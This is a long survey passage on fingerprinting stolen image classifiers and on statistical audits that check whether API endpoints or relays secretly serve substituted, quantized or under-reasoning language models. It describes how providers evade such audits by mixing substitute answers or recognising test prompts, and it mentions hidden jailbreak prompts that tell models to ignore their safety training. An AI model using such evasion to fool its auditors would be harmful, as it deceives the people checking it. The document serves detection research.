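Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, also measured how a model's outputs react to changes in its input, but applied the same change to every image. The owner uses the victim's weights to calculate a universal perturbation, a single pattern of pixel adjustments that makes a classifier mislabel almost any image it is added to. For each fingerprint, the tester sends the suspect 100 varied images, with and without the pattern, and records the 200 outputs. A small neural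 network, trained on fingerprints from the victim, known surrogates and independent models, then scores how similar the suspect's fingerprint is to the victim's.

On CIFAR-10, surrogates had an average similarity of about 0.99, and independent models had between 0.05 and 0.30, depending on their design. Peng and colleagues reported that 20 fingerprints, or up to 4,000 queries, identify a copy with more than 99.99 per cent confidence. The confidence figure comes from a test of whether the suspect's fingerprints score higher on average than those of independent models. It corresponds to a p-value below 0.0001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 10,000 tests.

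An accusation could still be wrong more often than once in 10,000 cases, because all 20 fingerprints come from the same suspect model. Taking more fingerprints measures that model more precisely but adds no information about how much independent models vary. Peng and colleagues had about 35 independent CIFAR-10 models left for testing. Even if none of them caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

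### Traces of the training data

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, looked for signs that a suspect model had learned from the victim's private training data. Training tends to push a classifier's decision boundary away from its training examples. If the suspect's boundary is unusually far from the victim's training images, the suspect may have learned from those images or from a model trained on them.

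The tester can measure the distance using labels alone. Starting from a training image, the tester adds random noise in steps, always in the same direction, until the suspect model's label changes. Thirty such walks per image give a profile of how much noise it takes to change the label. The tester does the same for public images and compares the two groups with a statistical test. Measuring 100 images can take up to 30,000 queries.

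With only ten private images, the test gave p-values of about 0.0001 for surrogates on CIFAR-10 and 0.675 for an independent model. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the p-values for surrogates were about 0.1, too high to support an accusation.

Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, found a flaw in Maini and colleagues' control. The independent model had been trained on the same public images that the test used for comparison, which made it less likely to be flagged than other independent models. Szyller and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training set in half, trained the victim model on one half and an independent model on the other, and ran the test again. It flagged the independent model as stolen, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸, and using more private images strengthened the false result. They argue that models trained on the same kind of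 data have similar decision boundaries even when they share no training examples. *Holmes* (2025) reports that dataset inference also wrongly flagged classifiers fine-tuned on different data as stolen from one another.

The test can also miss real theft. When Szyller and colleagues used adversarial training to train a model on the victim's data, the p-value rose to 0.15. Adversarial training also lowered the stolen model's accuracy by six percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100.

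### A baseline made of mistakes

By 2024 there were many schemes, tested on different models with different kinds of access. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) compared them by dividing each into three parts. The query part selects the probes, such as random images, boundary images or images the victim misclassifies. The representation turns the answers into a fingerprint, which may be a list of labels or, as in ModelDiff, a list of distances between answers. Detection compares the victim's and suspect's fingerprints and decides whether to flag the suspect, based on a threshold set using unrelated models.

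Godinot and colleagues rebuilt four schemes and recombined their parts into about 100 new ones, many of which did worse than the originals. One of the better changes was to start IPGuard's search from images the victim model misclassified, which raised IPGuard's detection rate by about 10 percentage points on one benchmark.

They also introduced a much simpler test, the Anna Karenina Heuristic, after Tolstoy's line that every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way:

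1. Take a labelled image, for instance from the victim's test set, that the victim gets wrong.
2. Send the image, unaltered, to the suspect.
3. If the suspect gives the same wrong label, flag it as stolen. Otherwise, treat it as innocent.

The owner can repeat this with many images and flag suspects that share enough of the mistakes. An exact copy shares them all. For a different model, Godinot and colleagues prove a lower limit on the chance that one image clears it:

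chance of clearing ≥ (d − suspect's error rate) / victim's error rate

Here d is the share of all images on which the two models disagree. If each model is wrong on 10 per cent of images and d is 15 per cent, testing an innocent suspect on a random image will clear it 15 per cent of the time. Testing it on an image that the victim gets wrong will clear it at least (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.10, or 50 per cent, of the time.

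The table gives the percentage of copies each method detected with 100 queries and a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent. SAC, from *Are You Stealing My Model?* (Guan, Liang and He, 2022), compares the suspect's answers to all the probes with one another and checks whether the victim's answers show the same pattern.

| Method | Fine-tuned copy | Pruned copy | Surrogate trained on probabilities | Surrogate trained on labels |
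|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 100 | 71 | 46 | 7 |
| IPGuard | 100 | 94 | 64 | 12 |
| ModelDiff | 100 | 94 | 59 | 14 |
| SAC | 100 | 92 | 81 | 59 |
| Anna Karenina Heuristic | 100 | 91 | 78 | 46 |

The baseline performed about as well as the elaborate schemes on modified copies and better than IPGuard and ModelDiff on surrogates. Only SAC did better than the baseline on surrogates, and SAC can also use images that the victim model misclassifies. Godinot and colleagues did not rerun conferrable examples or universal perturbations, so their comparison does not show whether the baseline would match those methods.

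Its success reflects the benchmarks as much as the methods. Every method in the table found every fine-tuned copy, even with random images, so including such copies raises all the scores without showing which method is better. The unrelated models were also too easy to tell apart from the copies. In SACBench, the benchmark that Guan and colleagues introduced along with SAC, copies shared many of the victim's mistakes and unrelated models shared few, with little variation in either group. That favors any test based on mistakes, including SAC. In practice, a tester may have to clear a competitor that trained its model on much the same data as the victim, and a benchmark without such models is a poor measure of false alarms.

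Later work has adopted the baseline. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compares its own scheme with the baseline, IPGuard and universal perturbations, and uses 120 independently trained models. *UniReFP* (2026) deals with copies of image models that have been repurposed for other tasks. All these schemes rely on whoever claims ownership to choose probes honestly, which someone making a false claim would not do.

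### From labels to text

The most useful lesson for testers of language models is to look for shared mistakes. Fang and colleagues apply this idea by keeping obscure questions that a language model consistently gets wrong. The classifier experiments also suggest that leaked weights will be easier to recognise than surrogates, particularly surrogates trained without access to probabilities.

The detection rates for classifiers do not carry over to language models. A classifier normally gives the same label each time for the same image, but a language model's answers to the same prompt vary. Boundary searches rely on changing pixels by tiny amounts, which has no equivalent in text because a word can only be replaced by another word. Because a language model's answers are not limited to ten labels, two models are less likely to give the same wrong date by chance, but they may both have been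 trained on the same website containing the error.

Calibration is even harder for frontier models. Lukas and colleagues trained 18 independent classifiers themselves, so they knew exactly what data each had learned from. Training that many independent frontier models to test one suspicion is infeasible, so the tester has to rely on other companies' models, whose training data is usually secret.

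## Sampling tests of whether an endpoint serves the model it names

Most tests of endpoints compare a sample of the endpoint's answers with a sample from the reference model, because a customer can calibrate such a test by querying the reference repeatedly. The simplest check is to ask the model what it is, which requires no reference.

### Asking the model its name

Many developers train their models to give their own name or maker, so "Who are you?" sometimes gets a correct answer, but a wrong answer does not show that anyone has substituted a model. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) asked such questions of models whose identity they knew. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, SOLAR-10.7B identified itself as GPT-3, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. Only one model they tested, an early Mistral 7B, correctly gave its exact version.

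A language model asked what it is cannot look up the answer, so it produces a likely one based on its training data and any system prompt (instructions that the operator adds before the user's message). If a developer fine-tunes a model on ChatGPT's outputs, some may introduce the speaker as ChatGPT, and the new model learns to do the same. Pasquini and colleagues consider this the usual cause of wrong names. It also explains why models that give a wrong name tend to give a famous one. In *STEMMA* (2026), which tests whether models keep to their own identity under pressure, most models that named another developer named companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

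*Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes models that identified themselves as Claude while running on users' own machines. No relay could have been passing the questions to Anthropic, so the name must have come from the models' training or instructions. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists related errors, including naming the wrong creator, claiming another model's abilities and linking to another model's documentation. A customer who saw any of these errors in an endpoint's answers might easily mistake them for signs of substitution.

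A correct name is no better as evidence, because a dishonest provider can put it in the system prompt. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were LLaMA, made by Meta. Asking the models to identify themselves then became a much less accurate test, although some models occasionally contradicted the instruction and named their real maker. Even without such an instruction, the models gave only a family name and a developer, and fewer than 5 per cent of their answers about size or numerical precision were right. Asking a model what it is therefore cannot detect the substitution a provider is most likely to try, a smaller or quantized model from the same family.

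### Measuring whether two samples differ

Gao and colleagues designed Model Equality Testing to detect such changes from text alone. The tester sends each prompt several times to both the reference model and the endpoint, with the same sampling settings.

The test needs a measure of similarity, which statisticians call a kernel. Gao and colleagues use the Hamming kernel, a count of matching tokens:

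k(y, y′) = number of positions i where yᵢ = y′ᵢ

They compare only completions of the same prompt. They then combine three averages into a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = average k within the reference sample + average k within the endpoint sample − 2 × average k between the samples

The averages within each sample leave out comparisons of a completion with itself. When the two sources have the same distribution, all three averages should be about equal and the MMD should be close to zero. When the sources differ, completions match better within the samples than between them, and the MMD rises.

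Suppose the reference model returns "a b c" and "a b d", and the endpoint returns "a e f" and "a e c", where each letter is a token. The two reference completions match in two positions, and so do the two endpoint completions. There are four ways to pair a reference completion with an endpoint completion:

| | "a e f" | "a e c" |
|---|---|---|
| "a b c" | 1 | 2 |
| "a b d" | 1 | 1 |

The average between the samples is 5/4, or 1.25, so the MMD is 2 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.5.

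To judge whether 1.5 is unusually large, the tester can use a permutation test. If both sources run the same model, the labels "reference" and "endpoint" are interchangeable. The tester pools the completions, splits them into two groups in other ways and recalculates the MMD for each split. The p-value is the share of splits with an MMD of at least 1.5.

Here, grouping "a b c" with "a e c" gives an MMD of 0, and grouping "a b c" with "a e f" gives −1.5. The original split has the highest value of the three, so p = 1/3. Four completions allow only these three splits, so p could not fall below 1/3 even if the two sources had no token in common. With ten completions from each source, there are 92,378 splits, and the tester can calculate the MMD for a random selection of them.

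In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues instead repeatedly drew both samples from the reference model and recorded how large the MMD became by chance. This requires many more reference completions than permutation does. When they repeated some experiments with permutations, the test had similar power.

They also tried a kernel that counts only identical completions. In principle, it can detect any difference between two distributions given enough samples, but long completions are almost never identical, so small samples contain very few matches. The Hamming kernel also uses partial matches, but it depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. For example, one model might answer "red car" or "blue bus" with equal probability, while another answers "red bus" or "blue car" with equal probability. Each word appears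 equally often at each position in both models' answers, so the expected MMD is zero even though the models never give the same answer.

### How often the test detects a change

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power on models they had altered themselves. Each prompt was an instruction to continue a 100-character fragment of Wikipedia in English, German, Spanish, French or Russian. They used 25 prompts at a time, limited completions to 50 tokens and set the temperature to 1. They obtained the median power of 77.4 per cent under these conditions, with an average of ten completions per prompt from each source.

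The median conceals large differences between models. The table gives the percentage of altered endpoints that the test flagged, along with its false-alarm rate.

| Reference model | Watermarked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100 | 93 | 79 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62 | 100 | 8 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 72 | 89 | 30 | 4 |
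| Gemma-2 9B | 43 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The test can reliably detect 8-bit weights behind an endpoint for Llama-3.1 70B, but for Gemma-2 9B it flags them no more often than it flags the genuine model. A pass is therefore weak evidence that an endpoint serves the genuine model until the tester has measured the test's power for that particular model and alteration.

The test's power also depends on the choice of prompts. For Llama-3 8B, the test detected 8-bit weights 11 per cent of the time with English fragments and 100 per cent of the time with French ones. Using more prompts raised the power too, provided the tester collected proportionally more completions.

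The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from the full 32-bit version. This is not a serious failing for most customers, since 16-bit precision is commonly accepted. Gao and colleagues treated both versions as genuine in their survey of 31 commercial endpoints.

Fine-tuning was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or code. After one pass through the data, the test flagged the model more than half the time, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

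Replacing a model with a different one usually changes the output text far more than quantizing it does. To compare models with different vocabularies, Gao and colleagues had to count matching characters instead of tokens, which makes the test less sensitive. The test still detected most swaps between unrelated models every time. It was less reliable within the Llama family, where it detected swaps between pairs such as Llama-3.1 8B and 70B about 75 per cent of the time.

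That figure comes from using the 8B model as the reference and the 70B model as the substitute. A provider trying to save money would instead claim to serve the 70B model but serve the 8B one, and in that case power was only 53 per cent. The MMD is the same in both directions, but the threshold depends on how much the reference model's own answers vary.

More samples can make up for the loss of sensitivity. When the test compared characters, its detection rate for 8-bit weights in Llama-3 8B rose from 30 per cent with ten completions per prompt to 96 per cent with 50. Gao and colleagues estimated that such an audit would cost under $5.

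A flagged endpoint may be running the right weights. The test flagged models sampled at temperature 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1 at least 97 per cent of the time, so an honest provider that ignores the requested temperature will probably fail it.

### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Sending the same prompt ten times can alert a provider that someone is testing the endpoint. Zhu, Ye and colleagues avoid this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* by sending each prompt to the endpoint only once. Their 100 prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT, so they look like ordinary traffic. For each prompt, the tester checks whether the endpoint's answer is typical of 100 answers that a local copy of the reference model gives to the same prompt.

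The test works as follows:

1. For each token in an answer, find its position in the reference model's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least likely.
2. Take the logarithm of each position and average these over the answer. If the tokens were in positions 1, 1 and 4, the score is (0 + 0 + 1.39) / 3, or 0.46. An answer made up entirely of the most likely tokens scores 0.
3. Work out what fraction of the 100 reference answers score lower than the endpoint's answer, placing it at random among any ties. If 30 score lower and 10 score the same, the fraction falls somewhere between 0.30 and 0.40.
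4. Repeat this for every prompt and test whether the fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The fractions should be evenly spread if the endpoint serves the reference model, because each answer is then another draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If a substitute often produces words to which the reference model assigns low probability, its fractions will cluster near 1.

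The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the fractions depart from an even spread. With n fractions sorted from lowest to highest, its statistic is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

where rᵢ is the i-th fraction and the sum runs over all n. With four prompts, evenly spread fractions would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the endpoint's fractions are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, ω² is 0.02. If they are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, ω² is 0.61, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold of about 0.46.

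Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the MMD test for cases where a provider sends only some requests to a substitute model. They varied the substitute's share of requests from none to all and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that could not detect the substitute would still average about 5 per cent because of false alarms.

| Substitute | Rank-based test (%) | MMD test (%) |
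|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 64.2 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 13.2 | 15.8 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 39.2 | 21.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Mistral or Gemma with a hidden jailbreaking prompt | 85.8 to 89.5 | 75.3 to 81.6 |

The rank-based test was better than the MMD test at detecting 4-bit weights and hidden prompts that tell the model to ignore its safety training. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit weights. Each test was limited to 100 answers from the endpoint, which for the MMD test meant ten answers to each of ten prompts. Gao and colleagues used 250 answers, so the table compares the tests on a small sample and does not show the best the MMD test can do. The rank-based test also needed 10,000 answers from the local copy.

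Scoring by likelihood makes the rank-based test less sensitive to formatting. When one provider left out the space at the start of Mistral's answers, every later character moved by one position, and the MMD test flagged the endpoint every time. After the space was restored, the MMD test flagged it 21 per cent of the time. The rank-based test flagged the endpoint 19 per cent of the time even without the space restored.

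### Training a classifier to recognise models

The MMD and rank-based tests compare an endpoint with one named model. If the endpoint fails, the customer may also want to know which model it is serving. Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap to identify that model from among many candidates. They wanted questions that different models answer differently but that any one model answers similarly whatever its settings.

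Eight questions that worked well together were selected from about 50 promising ones. Useful kinds included questions about the model's training, harmful requests that most models refuse, ethical questions such as "Is racism wrong?", and sentences that mix languages. Asking who created the model was also useful, because even a false answer can help identify it. For example, a model that consistently and falsely claims to be GPT-4 can be distinguished from one that correctly calls itself Phi.

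LLMmap converts each question and answer into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and a small neural network learns which patterns belong to which model. Pasquini and colleagues trained it on 42 models, each under 75 combinations of system prompt, sampling settings and request structure, then tested it on combinations not used in training. It identified the right model about 90 per cent of the time after three questions and 95.3 per cent after eight. Accuracy was lowest, at about 85 per cent, for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it tended to confuse with a fine-tuned version of the same model.

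New models appear too often to retrain the classifier for each one. A second version of LLMmap therefore stores a numerical signature for each model and looks for the closest match, so a tester can add a model by recording its signature. This version was 91 per cent accurate on models used in its training and 81 per cent accurate on models added later.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used LLMmap in an audit of unofficial API services, but the tool is less accurate on derived models than on unmodified ones. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used the released software to match 22 suspect models to their possible parents. LLMmap ranked the correct parent first for only 5 of them and in the top three for 11. A customer who needs to know whether an endpoint serves exactly the advertised weights needs a finer test, because LLMmap is designed to ignore differences in system prompts and settings and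 reports the nearest known model.

### Sampling one-word answers

Newer methods collect many very short answers instead of a few long ones. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses prompts such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Each query uses a few dozen input tokens and a single output token, so the tester can repeat it many times. Language models return some numbers more often than others, and how often each one appears depends on the model's vocabulary, training data and later fine-tuning. A substitute is unlikely to return the numbers with exactly the same frequencies.

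*Forty Questions* (2026) compares an endpoint's one-word answers with profiles of 94 models and scores each profile by how well it accounts for the answers. Suppose model A answers "42" to 30 per cent of queries and model B to 10 per cent. Each "42" from the endpoint raises A's score relative to B's by ln(0.30/0.10), or about 1.1.

The full ranking is more informative than the top match alone. An endpoint advertised as Llama 4 Maverick best matched Gemma 4 31B, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 profiles, which is very hard to explain as sampling noise. An endpoint advertised as Kimi K2.5 best matched the earlier Kimi K2, with K2.5 in second place. Small gaps at the top are weaker evidence because they can depend on the reference sample. When the researchers replaced the GLM 4.7 profile with answers collected from other endpoints on the day of the audit, one GLM 4.7 endpoint dropped to second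 place, 0.09 per question behind Qwen 3.7 Plus.

### Providers who mix or disguise models

Cai and colleagues tested several kinds of check against providers who try to avoid detection. Some of the checks failed when the provider simply quantized the model. The researchers trained text classifiers to tell the outputs of four models from those of their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training examples per version. Accuracy was between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent, about the same as guessing. The same kind of classifier had earlier told different models apart about 98 per cent of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80 per cent of the time.

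The MMD test detected quantization in large models but not reliably in small ones, where its power stayed below 20 per cent and was usually close to 5 per cent. Cai and colleagues then simulated a provider that served Llama 70B models but sent a randomly chosen share of requests to 8-bit versions. When 20 per cent of requests went to the 8-bit versions, the test's power fell to about 5 per cent, so it flagged the dishonest provider no more often than an honest one.

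Mixing substitute responses with genuine ones makes substitution hard to detect because the MMD is a squared distance between the average features of two distributions. If a provider sends a share s of its requests to a substitute, its average moves a fraction s of the way towards the substitute's, and the expected MMD falls to s² times its value under full substitution. At 20 per cent substitution, the expected MMD is only 4 per cent of that value, and the tester needs roughly 25 times as many samples to achieve the same power as under full substitution. The rank-based test has the same difficulty because its statistic also depends on a squared difference.

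A tester can still catch mixing when the models differ enough. The method in *KBF*, which asks questions about obscure facts, detected all 155 economically relevant substitutions in its evaluation. It also detected mixing when the share of substituted requests was high enough to be worthwhile for a provider. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates what share of a relay's requests goes to the substitute. For a customer, this may be more useful than a yes-or-no result, since diverting 5 per cent of requests is a different problem from diverting 80 per cent.

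A provider can also try to recognise tests and send only those requests to the genuine model, using the cheaper model for everything else. Cai and colleagues point out that this is simple when the prompts are well known, as with public benchmarks or identity questions. The provider can compare each request with a list of known test prompts. The eight LLMmap questions are published, so a provider can recognise them in the same way.

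Pasquini and colleagues tested a related defence, in which the application detects answers that mention a model's name or refuse a request and replaces them. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. Other kinds of questions restored most of the lost accuracy, and with 30 randomly chosen everyday requests LLMmap was about 90 per cent accurate. A provider would find it hard to treat everyday test requests differently without doing the same to its customers' requests. Zhu and colleagues used real conversations for the same reason, but they have not tested their method against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider might predict which prompts would produce unusual ranks and send those to the genuine model.

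According to Cai and colleagues, log probabilities give much stronger evidence than text because the tester can compare the model's numerical outputs directly instead of estimating them from samples. But providers decide whether to return log probabilities. Of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues reviewed in March 2025, four returned none and two returned only the value for the chosen token. A provider that recognises a test prompt can also return the named model's log probabilities along with its text.

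### Trusted hardware as an alternative

Because of these limits, Cai and colleagues suggest that providers prove which model they run instead of leaving customers to infer it. The provider would run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator cannot secretly alter. The hardware can sign a statement identifying the software and weights loaded there, and a customer can check that statement against the published model. Unlike a statistical test, this check could reveal even a slight change to the weights without requiring the customer to collect samples. The customer would still need to know that the answers came from the protected machine and not from another one behind the same endpoint.

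Cryptographic proofs could give a similar guarantee without special hardware, but they are far too slow for large language models. Gao and colleagues cite a system that needed 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image classifier. Trusted hardware slows the model much less, but it requires suitable processors and a provider willing to use them. A relay that secretly substitutes models has no reason to use such hardware, so its customers would still have to rely on sampling.

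## Tests that allow for honest differences in how a model is served

An honest provider can serve the right model and still fail a sampling test because of how it serves it. For example, Gao and colleagues' test nearly always flagged endpoints that used a different temperature. Providers also differ in where they cut off unlikely tokens, what system prompt they add, how precisely they store the weights, and whether they penalize repeated words. They rarely document these choices.

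Such choices can change a model's answers as much as swapping the model. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DistDNA*, compared the answers of 41 models on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved a model's answers by 0.975 on average, while different models from the same family were 0.943 apart. Both figures are so close to the maximum that the gap between them means little, but the temperature change also had the larger effect on a second measure with no maximum.

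A tester can allow for these differences by widening the null hypothesis from "this endpoint answers like my reference sample" to "this endpoint serves the named model in one of these acceptable ways". Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis. The tester may reject it only if the answers fit none of the acceptable set-ups.

The wider hypothesis makes the test less powerful. Suppose a test counts strange answers, and an honest endpoint rarely gives more than 3 in 200 at default settings but can give up to 9 with a strong repetition penalty. The threshold then has to be 9 for every endpoint, so a provider that uses default settings can mix in several substitute answers without being caught. The tester also has to decide which set-ups to accept, and that depends on what the provider promised.

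A test can store references for several set-ups. Hu and colleagues collected eight sets of answers from each of 115 models, at various temperatures and top_p values between 0.7 and 1, and matched an unknown model to the nearest set. With four answers to each of 20 prompts, they identified the right model 81 per cent of the time, although the unknown model's temperature could be as low as 0.1. But their method always picks one of the 115 models, so it cannot detect when an endpoint matches none of them.

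### Separating a change of settings from a substitute

*API-TAIL* (Mei and colleagues, 2026), which the company TokenRhythm published in October, tests a composite null directly. The test is designed to detect providers that send a small share of requests to a cheaper model. A change of settings shifts all the answers somewhat, while a substitute adds a few answers that are very unlike the named model's, and the test relies on this difference. The tester needs the named model's weights, but only text from the endpoint, with one answer per prompt.

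1. **Score each answer.** The tester runs the answer through the named model and adds up the surprisal of its tokens. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a token's probability, so a token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 and one with probability 0.01 has 4.61. The model's probabilities also give the total surprisal to expect and its variance. The score is

   z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / √variance

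If an answer has a total surprisal of 75, an expected surprisal of 54 and a variance of 36, then z = (75 − 54) / 6 = 3.5.

2. **Fit one temperature to the whole batch.** The tester recalculates the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01, and keeps the temperature at which they add up to nearly zero. If a provider samples at 0.7 and the tester scores the answers at 1.0, they all look too predictable and most scores are negative. Scoring them at about 0.7 removes this shift.

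3. **Count the answers that still score above 3.** The answer in the example would count if it still scored 3.5 at the fitted temperature.

4. **Compare the count with a threshold.** The tester generates answers with a local copy of the model in 16 to 19 acceptable set-ups and simulates many audits of each. For each set-up, the tester finds the count that no more than 5 per cent of honest audits exceed. The highest of these counts is the threshold, and the tester flags any endpoint that exceeds it.

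A few answers from a substitute model hardly affect the fitted temperature. In one experiment, replacing 10 per cent of the answers raised the average fitted temperature from 0.498 to 0.567, so the substitute's answers still stood out.

If the scores followed a normal distribution, an honest endpoint would produce a score above 3 only about once in four audits of 200 answers. The experiments used thresholds of 5 to 8 answers per audit, which shows how many odd answers some honest set-ups produce even after the temperature adjustment.

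### What API-TAIL detects

Mei and colleagues tested endpoints for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, through OpenRouter, a marketplace with many providers. They classed 26 as ordinary honest endpoints, based on the providers' documentation and a short check that each one obeyed the temperature setting. If any of the 26 was dishonest, the measured false-alarm rate would be too high.

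The audits used two kinds of request. One fixed the temperature at 0.5 and limited answers to 30 tokens. The other used each provider's default settings, as an ordinary user might, and allowed answers of up to 400 tokens. With 200 requests per audit, no honest endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9 per cent.

The table gives the percentage of audits that detected a provider replacing 10 per cent of its answers, again with 200 requests. The other 90 per cent came from a local copy of the named model at default settings.

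| Named model | Substitute | Short answers | User settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33 | 69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83 | 99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 100 |
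| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99 | 100 |

Power was at least 69 per cent in 13 of the 16 cases. All three exceptions involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the named model. Doubling the number of requests raised power from 33 to 62 per cent in one of these cases and from 42 to 71 in another.

It did not help in the third, where the developer's own platform served Qwen3.6-27B at user settings. Power never exceeded 7 per cent, even when this substitute supplied a quarter of the answers, so a provider that quietly kept serving the old release in this way would almost always pass the test. The substitute's long answers evidently seldom score above 3, so collecting more of them adds little evidence.

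Mei and colleagues also adapted the MMD and rank-based tests, setting thresholds that tolerated the same honest set-ups. Neither adapted test had any power against 10 per cent substitution in short answers. The MMD is a squared distance, so a small share of substitute answers barely raises it, whereas a different temperature affects every answer. With a threshold high enough to allow for the temperature difference, the test therefore misses the substitution. Both tests can still work well when the tester knows the endpoint's settings.

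Without the temperature adjustment, API-TAIL's power fell to zero in three of the four combinations of model and request type. The method used to fit the temperature also matters. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, gave almost the same temperature, but it gives more weight to high-variance answers and left more high scores in some honest set-ups. For Qwen at user settings, this raised the threshold from 5 to 10 and cut power by 63 percentage points.

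The list of acceptable set-ups matters just as much. The developer's own Qwen3.8-27B endpoint applies a presence penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written. When Mei and colleagues removed penalties from the list, their test flagged this endpoint in 27 per cent of audits with short answers. An honest provider can also fail if its set-up isn't on the list. One Qwen endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent at user settings.

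The list can also be too permissive for some customers. It includes 4-bit weights, and endpoints that served 4-bit versions passed nearly every audit that used short answers. A customer who paid for full precision would have to remove those set-ups from the list and recalibrate the test.

Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. But the tester must have the model's weights, so the method cannot check whether a relay serves Claude or GPT-6.

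### Low-cost tests for closed models

For closed models, the tester can compare a relay with the developer's official endpoint. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, from October 2026, uses five prompts that ask the model to choose from a fixed set of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. The tester sends each prompt to the relay 50 times, then uses a chi-squared test for each prompt to compare the answer frequencies with those in 1,000 stored answers from the official endpoint.

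The method then combines the five p-values in a way that gives great weight to small ones:

T = average of tan(π(0.5 − p))

combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T) / π

Suppose one prompt gives p = 0.001 and the other four give 0.5. Then T is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005, whereas a simple average of the p-values would be 0.4. One revealing prompt is therefore enough to flag the relay, which helps when the relay recognises some of the prompts and sends only those to the genuine model.

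The researchers replaced each of 16 advertised models with each of the others, for a total of 240 combinations. Even in the hardest case, with Tencent's Hy3 replacing GLM-5.3, the combined p-value averaged below 0.005. They estimated costs for four of the advertised models and found that an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus at most $0.96 to collect the reference answers once.

But this test still uses a single reference set-up. When the researchers changed how the right model was served, the results varied widely. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69 per cent of audits after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, while DeepSeek Flash passed no more than 1 per cent after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase.

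*What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026) tests whether a relay answers questions as accurately as the advertised model should. Accuracy should depend less on temperature or style than exact wording does. In simulations, the test detected weak substitutes when they supplied a moderate share of the answers, but a relay could still pass when a related model supplied a substantial share. These results are optimistic because the researchers chose the questions using the same substitute answers that they later mixed in.

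### Comparing a service with itself

A relay can also cheat without changing the model. Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they answer. Higher effort produces more tokens, so a relay that pays by the token but charges its customers a flat fee can save money by secretly lowering the setting.

*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tests, without a reference model, whether a relay provides the reasoning effort the customer pays for. Its method, SWAP, sends the relay the same puzzle once at that effort and once at a lower effort, in random order. A program marks both answers. Because both requests go through the same service, any hidden system prompt or unusual temperature should affect both.

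SWAP takes cheating as its null hypothesis. If the relay gives both requests the same low effort, either answer is equally likely to be better. Only a consistent advantage for the paid request counts as evidence that the relay honours the setting. The evidence after a series of puzzles is

E = ∫₀¹ (1 + f)ˢ (1 − f)ᵈ⁻ˢ df

where d is the number of puzzles on which one answer was better than the other, and s is the number of these on which the paid answer was better. E is a gambler's average winnings per unit staked, where f is the fraction of current wealth bet on the paid answer each time. Seven wins in a row give an E of 31.9, while five wins and two losses give only 1.3.

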